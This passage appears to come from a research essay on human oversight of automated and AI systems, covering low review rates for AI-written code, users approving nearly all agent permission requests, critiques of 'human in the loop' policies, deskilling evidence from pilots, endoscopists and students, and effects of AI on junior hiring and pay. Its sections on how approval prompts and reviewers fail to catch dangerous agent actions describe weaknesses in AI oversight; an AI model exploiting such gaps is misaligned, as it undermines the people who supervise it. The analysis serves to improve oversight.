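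In open-source projects, people also review AI-written code changes less often than other changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. For AI-written changes, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

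This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. The review rate for "fleet operators", the paper's name for one such group, fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents came into use, to below 30%. These contributors already had less of their work reviewed than others did, and agents seem to have widened the difference.

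### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent can ask its user for permission before each risky step, which in principle gives the user complete control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were dangerous.

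In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew it was a study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

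The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them. The decline during a session resembles Mackworth's result, but fatigue can't be the main explanation, because most testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

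When the agent instead shows users a plan for the whole task, they reject 39% of plans. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for commands. Still, users are clearly willing to say no when they have a real choice to consider. It may be better to ask them a few questions about what the agent should do than hundreds about how to do it.

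Experienced users seem to move in this direction on their own. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

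Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the interruptions don't show that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Oversight on paper

Many governments rely on human oversight despite this evidence. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials be able to overrule the machine, and others call for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require.

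He also thought such policies could do harm, because an agency that would otherwise have had to abandon a flawed algorithm can keep it by pointing to the official who reviews its output. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his warning that this allows agencies "to shirk accountability for any harms that result". They add that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests a safeguard but doesn't specify what the person can see or change.

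They also argue that most of these systems have no feedback loop. A miller who sets the wrong speed can soon feel that the flour is bad. But when a loan officer approves a machine's decision to reject an applicant, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so the officer can do this for years without learning which refusals were mistakes.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases was the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, after which attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared to take over.

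The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bears some blame, because she had been looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed that job, removed the second operator and done little to make sure the remaining one paid attention. The safety board identified Uber's failings as well as hers.

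Green would keep human oversight, but he would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that people can actually oversee it in the way proposed, before the agency may use it. This is stricter than requiring a person's sign-off, and arguably stricter than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires designers to make effective oversight possible.

### Making oversight work

A firm that can't check everything can direct its checkers to the work most likely to be wrong. Suppose software ranks the 10,000 daily replies by risk, and the riskiest 480 contain 30 of the 100 mistakes. The checker then catches 24 mistakes instead of 4. She also finds one mistake for every 20 replies she reads, which may make it easier to stay alert. But 76 mistakes still reach customers, and some may be of a kind the software never ranks as risky. She could check for these by spending part of each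 day on a random sample of the low-ranked replies.

In a survey reported by *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers already used AI to decide which changes deserved the most attention. There is less evidence on how much this helps. Ye and colleagues' method for directing human answers to the hardest questions saved little in a real survey, but up to 22.7% in a simulation where the AI's reliability varied more. The method is also designed to estimate averages, such as how many customers like a product, and a firm can know its average error rate precisely without knowing which customer received the wrong reply.

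Better interfaces might help as well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades, and wanted an interface that showed how the AI had reached its decisions.

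The groups then designed such interfaces on paper, but the study didn't test whether the designs would help anyone catch more mistakes. Bainbridge cautions that people remember information better when they have to work out what it means, so an operator with a perfectly clear display may learn less about the process and be less prepared when something unusual happens.

Faas and colleagues also cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own attention and actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. The operator in Tempe had the power to intervene because she had a brake pedal, and she could have seen when to use it by watching the road. A manager who has three minutes to review a dismissal may be well motivated but lack the knowledge to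 see whether she should intervene.

Accountability can improve motivation to some extent. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors from automation bias. This doesn't contradict Elish, because the students knew in advance what they would answer for and were able to do it well. Blaming someone afterwards for failing at a task she could not have performed has no such benefit.

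Time is harder to provide because it costs money. To read all 10,000 replies, the firm in the example would need 21 checkers instead of one, and they would still miss 20 of the 100 mistakes. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. At the company they studied, the share of changes that skipped it grew as the work piled up.

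The authority to stop a machine is also of little use to a monitor if the damage is done before she understands the problem. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A machine that can't simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight, needs either automatic protection or a person with enough time and practice to stabilize it. She thought failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

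## Whether people keep skills they rarely use

Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency needs skills she rarely uses, because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge expected operators to lose these skills through lack of practice. People call this deskilling, but they also use the word for two other problems that need different remedies.

A pilot who flew well by hand 20 years ago but flies badly now has lost a skill. A pilot who trained on automated aircraft and never learned to fly well by hand has not lost a skill, but she will be no more useful in an emergency than the first pilot. A pilot who can still fly well by hand may become less attentive whenever she expects the machine to help. She will improve again once the machine is gone, so retraining her would waste money.

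To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to test them without the machine before and after a long period of using it, preferably alongside similar people who never used it. They can show that a skill never formed by randomly assigning some beginners to learn with the machine and then testing all the beginners without it. They can detect slackening by comparing how people work with the machine to how they work some time after it is removed.

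Ordinary work records can't show well whether people keep their skills, because they record what people produce with the machine's help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current systems for tracking AI use mostly capture people using skills they already have, and don't show whether newcomers are acquiring any. Controlled experiments can measure that, but only on a small scale.

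### What pilots forget

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognizing abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly all the time, but automatic systems do much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots, who had nearly 18,000 flying hours each on average, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. With the autopilot off, and without the display that shows pilots which control movements to make, they mostly kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude, although only two of them practised flying that way even occasionally.

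The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they didn't check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

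The researchers also switched off the warning system and made some instruments give false readings. When one altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong. Five of them didn't check the other altimeters, which were working, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

Stephen Casner, who led the study, told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, and tend to last once learned well. Cognitive skills, by contrast, require people to stop and think. If he is right, the flying skills closest to judgement fade fastest.

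The simulator study can't prove that the pilots had lost these skills, because nobody had tested them earlier. Loss is a reasonable explanation for the navigation errors, since all 16 said they had trained thoroughly with radio beacons and none still practised. It is a less convincing explanation for the instrument failures, because pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the rest. Slides from NASA suggest this may be because airlines practise each kind of abnormal event with a single example. A pilot may then learn the example without ever acquiring the general skill.

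Inattention may also have contributed. The pilots' minds wandered 20% of the time when they used the flight computer and 5% of the time when they didn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Perhaps these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing and so lost the habit of navigating, but easily distracted people might navigate badly anyway.

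Hand-flying also benefits from practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots flew an approach and landing by hand, and their level of practice and training made a significant difference.

#### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at night and at high altitude. According to the French accident investigators' final report, published in 2012, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognized the stall, although the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and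 a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The investigators found that the two co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The accident is therefore better evidence of a skill that never formed than of one that was forgotten, although people often cite it as an example of pilots who had forgotten how to fly. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

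In a very similar failure in the 747 simulator, Casner and colleagues blocked the system that supplies the airspeed readings, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times.

### The Polish colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer, so researchers can use the rate to measure skill in ordinary practice.

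Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

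Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After the clinics introduced it, the doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

Something other than AI could still have caused the fall, because the study didn't include similar clinics that carried on without AI. Patients in the later period, for example, were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and symptoms barely changed the estimate.

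The workload is a more serious problem. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors may well miss more growths, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Clinics that started with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which could happen if chance had raised their initial rates.

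In the second period, the same doctors had a rate of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI seems to help. But both rates were lower than the rate before the clinics had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated. However, a heavier workload could produce the same pattern, because it would lower both later rates.

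The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't fall, but they are too rare for this to be very reassuring. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The researchers later called their work hypothesis-generating.

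#### A different result in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

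| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish doctors may therefore have slackened temporarily without losing any skill. Two laboratory experiments give this some support. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when they had AI, and in the other, doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

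The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against skill loss than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. AI hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group's normal improvement over two years could have hidden some loss.

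Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held up over three years after AI was introduced. This study has the same problem, that the doctors were improving anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. So experienced doctors may lose skill when they use AI, but nobody has shown it convincingly.

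### Skills that never form

The evidence about beginners is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about 50 classrooms. Some pupils practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All then sat an exam without AI.

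During practice, pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In the exam, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. They had used it as a "crutch", as the researchers put it. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have overestimated how much pupils learned with either tool.

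Adults learning at work can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower. On average, they also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant.

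The researchers watched recordings of every session and identified six ways of using the assistant. Three of them preserved learning: asking only about concepts, asking for explanations along with the code, and having the assistant write the code and then working to understand it. According to InfoQ (2026), programmers who asked about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had the AI generate their code scored below 40%. However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. There were also only about four people for each pattern.

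Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. This is a problem for tool designers, because beginners may work faster with a tool that helps them avoid errors but learn less as a result.

#### Good work that hides a weak grasp

A coding agent edits the program directly, which leaves even less for its user to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent produced more accurate websites in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

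All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

The students had also taken a quiz on web programming at the start. A high score predicted a good website among those with the chatbot, but not among those with the agent, because nearly everyone in that group made a good one. The students who knew more still understood their code better, but an employer couldn't have identified them from the finished websites alone.

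*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds a similar problem in the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers. A pattern suggesting AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a stronger shift towards the same pattern was associated with better performance without AI. Someone who uses AI to avoid practice can leave the same records as someone who uses it to get more out of practice, and a contest that bans AI helps to tell them apart. These findings are correlations, and talented people may both qualify for elite contests and use AI more wisely.

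### When a lost skill matters

Few people mind being slow at long division, since they have calculators. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue something similar about doctors in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. If AI reliably points out growths, a doctor can spend less effort watching for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

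Patients can be better off with AI even if doctors lose some of their unaided skill. Suppose doctors find growths in 28 of every 100 patients before they start using AI. Afterwards, they find growths in 33 with AI but only 22 without it. If the AI is available for 95% of examinations, they find growths in about 32 on average, more than before. The AI would have to be unavailable for about 45% of examinations before patients were worse off. The Polish figures don't show this benefit, because the rate with AI was below the original rate, although that difference could be due to chance.

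The calculation assumes that the AI either works or is switched off. When it is switched on but wrong, the doctor has to notice a growth that it missed, and nothing warns her to look harder this time. Calculators rarely cause this problem because they make almost no mistakes of their own, and a rough estimate, which takes much less skill than long division, will catch most typing errors. But checking a program or a diagnosis often takes much the same knowledge as producing it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers with AI did worse on a quiz that left out code-writing and tested the skills a supervisor needs, which are reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts.

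Emergencies are difficult because better machines give people less practice at handling them. Say a pilot makes 200 flights a year and the automation fails dangerously once in 2,000 flights. She will face such a failure about once every ten years. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, she will face one about once a century, so most pilots who face one will never have dealt with one before. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year will still have about five such failures a year.

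Even so, the better system may be safer. With the old one, the airline had 50 failures a year. If practised crews lost control in one failure out of 100, there was a crash every two years. If unpractised crews lose control five times as often, the new system's five failures a year lead to a crash every four years, half as many as before. If the crews had kept their skill, there would be only one crash every 20 years. Practice has therefore become more valuable to the airline, while its pilots get less of it from ordinary flying.

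Managers who let software choose whom to hire or which product to drop might lose judgement the way pilots lose the ability to navigate. This is a theory and would be hard to test, because nobody can count a manager's good decisions as researchers count the adenomas a doctor finds.

### Keeping people in practice

Aviation has gone furthest in making practice compulsory. In 2013 the American Federal Aviation Administration published a rule that gave airlines until 2019 to start training pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, a situation the crew of flight 447 failed to handle. Simulators let pilots practise handling failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise in the air. Casner and colleagues also cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive skills such as navigation. But pilots need to practise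 a variety of failures, or they may learn to handle only the ones in the syllabus.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could also keep their skills by more actively following what the automation does. But they doubt whether this is possible, because people struggle to pay attention to a system that rarely fails.

In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and another letter in the same exchange recommends such sessions for trainees. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this is enough for experienced doctors. The doctors in that study performed 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule for practice, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular work without it didn't prevent the harm. Van de Sande and colleagues also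 want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline.

For beginners, changing the tool can help. GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm in the Turkish school. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI were at first as productive as people whose use of it was structured. When both groups later had to maintain the work without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the structured group.

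People may not choose such tools. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment knew they understood less with the agent but still preferred it because it was quick and easy. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents could discourage low-effort requests, such as pasting in the whole assignment, but users who find this annoying can switch to an agent that doesn't do it.

An employer could instead have junior staff do some of their work without AI. If a junior programmer works twice as fast with AI, spending one day a week without it reduces her output by 10%. This loss may be small compared with the harm of having nobody able to check the machines' work in ten years. But the employer bears the loss now, and by then the programmer may be working for a competitor.

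## What employers have paid for judgement so far

Pay and hiring offer a test of the three views, because employers who need more judgement than they can get should be paying more for it. If judgement gains value, pay should rise for work that is mostly deciding and evaluating, and employers should want more people to do it. If machines replace judgement, pay for it should stop rising once a machine can do the work for less, even for people with decades of experience. If people become supervisors, employers should compete for those who can already check a machine's work and lose interest in beginners.

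Fewer jobs for beginners would fit all three views, since machines may learn beginners' work first whatever happens later. Experienced people's pay is a better test, but it is harder to measure.

### A price that nobody quotes

Employers don't record how much of a worker's pay is for judgement. A hospital that pays a senior doctor more than a junior one is also paying for her speed, reputation and perhaps years of service. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for judgement, such as a worker's age, experience or occupation, or the decision-making duties in job advertisements. All of these can mislead, because some people learn little in 30 years and an employer can list strategic thinking in an advertisement for a job that involves none.

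Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, had a language model score 19,265 task descriptions from an American occupational database on whether each task mainly involves producing something or judging whether it is good enough. Four people also scored 200 of them. The model's scores agreed well with the people's average, but any two people differed by about 24 points on a 100-point scale. If people disagree this much about which tasks involve judging, nobody can work out exactly what employers pay for judgement.

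### Decisions and pay before generative AI

Until generative AI arrived, employers increasingly wanted people who could make decisions. The Harvard economist David Deming found that 34% of American jobs required decision-making in 2018, up from 6% in 1960, according to Axios' *Automation puts a premium on decision-making jobs* (2021). Almost half of that growth had come since 2007. Management and related occupations more than doubled their share of all wages over roughly the same period, to 32%.

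Deming (2021) finds in *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* that between 1960 and 2017, the growth in a typical American's earnings over a career more than doubled, and the age of peak earnings moved from the late 30s to the mid-50s. He attributes a substantial share of this to the growth in occupations that involve many decisions. In his model, workers predict what an action will achieve by drawing on similar decisions they have made before. Workers in routine jobs soon learn most of what there is to learn, while those whose cases vary a lot keep improving for decades, and their pay keeps rising.

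Pay can rise more steeply over a career because starting pay has fallen, even if employers pay no more for experience. If lawyers' pay used to rise from 30,000 to 60,000 pounds over a career and now rises from 20,000 to 60,000, it triples instead of doubling. But the spread of decision-making jobs makes it likely that demand for good decisions grew.

The model also suggests a reason why this trend may not continue. In the model, experience raises wages because it improves people's predictions, and according to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, AI makes prediction cheaper. For example, a worker who has seen 5,000 insurance claims may be worth less to an employer whose software has learned from five million.

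### The gap for young workers

The most widely discussed evidence since then comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work language models could do.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

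This gap grew because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was widest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do tasks themselves, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge taught in classrooms and complements the tacit knowledge people gain at work. Mid-career and senior employment did grow faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. This would be good news for human judgement if it lasts, but the figures would look the same if AI had learned to do beginners' work first.

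Studies of individual firms show a similar split. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the career records of about 65 million American workers, and counted a firm as adopting AI if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Gan reports that junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, while the trend in senior employment didn't change. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) puts these firms' cut in early-career hiring at 22%. The two figures are compatible because firms that hire fewer juniors still have the ones they hired earlier. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that British firms with high exposure to AI also slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

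### Other explanations for the gap

Young people in occupations exposed to AI may be struggling for other reasons. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject AI as the explanation for the payroll figures, and one alternative they raise is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other possibilities by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while allowing for other differences between them.

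| Difference allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. It isn't clear which figure is best. Adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, but it could also remove an effect unrelated to AI, if the pandemic damaged graduates' education.

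*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the decline began before ChatGPT's release, which also makes it harder to attribute to AI. In the payroll data, exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and had lost that advantage by late 2022. But their relative decline continued for more than three years after that, so it was more than a reversal of the earlier boom.

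The payroll firms may not represent the country, since too many of them are large. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data. In a large national survey it was only about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

#### Working from home

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. The two are easy to confuse because the jobs people can do from home are largely those that language models can help with. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they accounted for both AI and remote work at once, the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared, as Gan reports, while the effect of remote work remained.

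Remote work could hurt beginners most because they need more supervision than experienced workers and learn by watching senior colleagues, as The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior* (2026) explains. The timing also fits, since the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT, as Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, Fortune (2026) reports. In jobs that must be done in person, such as nursing, the gap between young and older workers widened briefly in 2020 and then returned to normal.

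Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young workers have also fallen behind in jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When the team followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as the payroll data allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may therefore come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and job advertisements and define juniors by role, while the payroll study defines them by age.

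Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Deming thinks the pandemic split up junior jobs and put their routine tasks into a form that machines can read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, when Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, they may partly be comparing remote workplaces with offices.

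If remote work explains most of the gap, employers may be avoiding beginners because they are hard to train at a distance. The gap would then be weak evidence of how machines have changed the value of experience.

#### Why graduate unemployment needn't jump

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists work by Fairlie and Wu among studies that find either no distinct fall in junior hiring or no rise in unemployment after language models arrived. Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.6% in March 2026, compared with 4.2% for workers overall, according to Fortune. But Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* shows that recent graduates were already doing worse than other workers before the pandemic. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, according to EPI's *Class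 of 2026*.

This is consistent with the payroll figures. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes an electrician widens the gap between occupations without becoming unemployed, though she won't learn to judge code even if she does well. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the payroll sample fell by only about 2%, because more of them worked in less exposed occupations.

### Whether pay has moved

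Pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers.

Averages can hide changes in pay within narrower groups. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay after inflation grew more slowly in exposed jobs than in others. Among older people starting new jobs, it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. The second result fits the idea that judgement is gaining value, because firms bidding for experience would have to offer new recruits more. The first result doesn't fit that idea, and both differences are small.

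Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs. A bank could double the bonus of its best credit analyst without changing these figures. Employers also adjust salaries slowly, and two effects may be cancelling out if AI is taking inexpert tasks from some jobs and expert tasks from others, as Autor and Thompson's theory allows.

By Gan's measure, employment has grown faster since at least 2012 in white-collar occupations with more judging and less producing, with no clear change after 2022. Between two occupations a typical distance apart on his scale, the one with more producing had about 6% less employment growth from 2019 to 2025, but about 1% more growth in average wages. The employment difference is mostly between broad groups, such as management and office support, so growing demand for managers and health professionals could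 explain it without AI.

An average wage can rise because lower-paid workers leave, so the wage result does not show that employers now value producing over judging. If an office has five clerks on 20 pounds an hour and five on 30, the average is 25 pounds. If three of the lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises to about 27 pounds, though nobody has had a pay rise.

Freelance pay can adjust faster than salaries. Four months after ChatGPT came out, writers on one online platform were earning 5.2% less a month, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is consistent with AI replacing writers, but monthly earnings depend on both pay rates and the amount of work, and the figure covers only one early period. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations exposed to AI were not consistently harmed, but those in occupations exposed to remote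 work earned less, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

Experience doesn't seem to be scarce everywhere, either. In May 2026, people with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level jobs, according to Indeed figures cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). A few people may have sent many of these applications, but workers whose judgement was in high demand would have little reason to apply for entry-level jobs.

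### More code, few more releases

Software offers a more direct test of whether human work has become a bottleneck. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Once developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, their output had grown much more at some stages of their work than at others.

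| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
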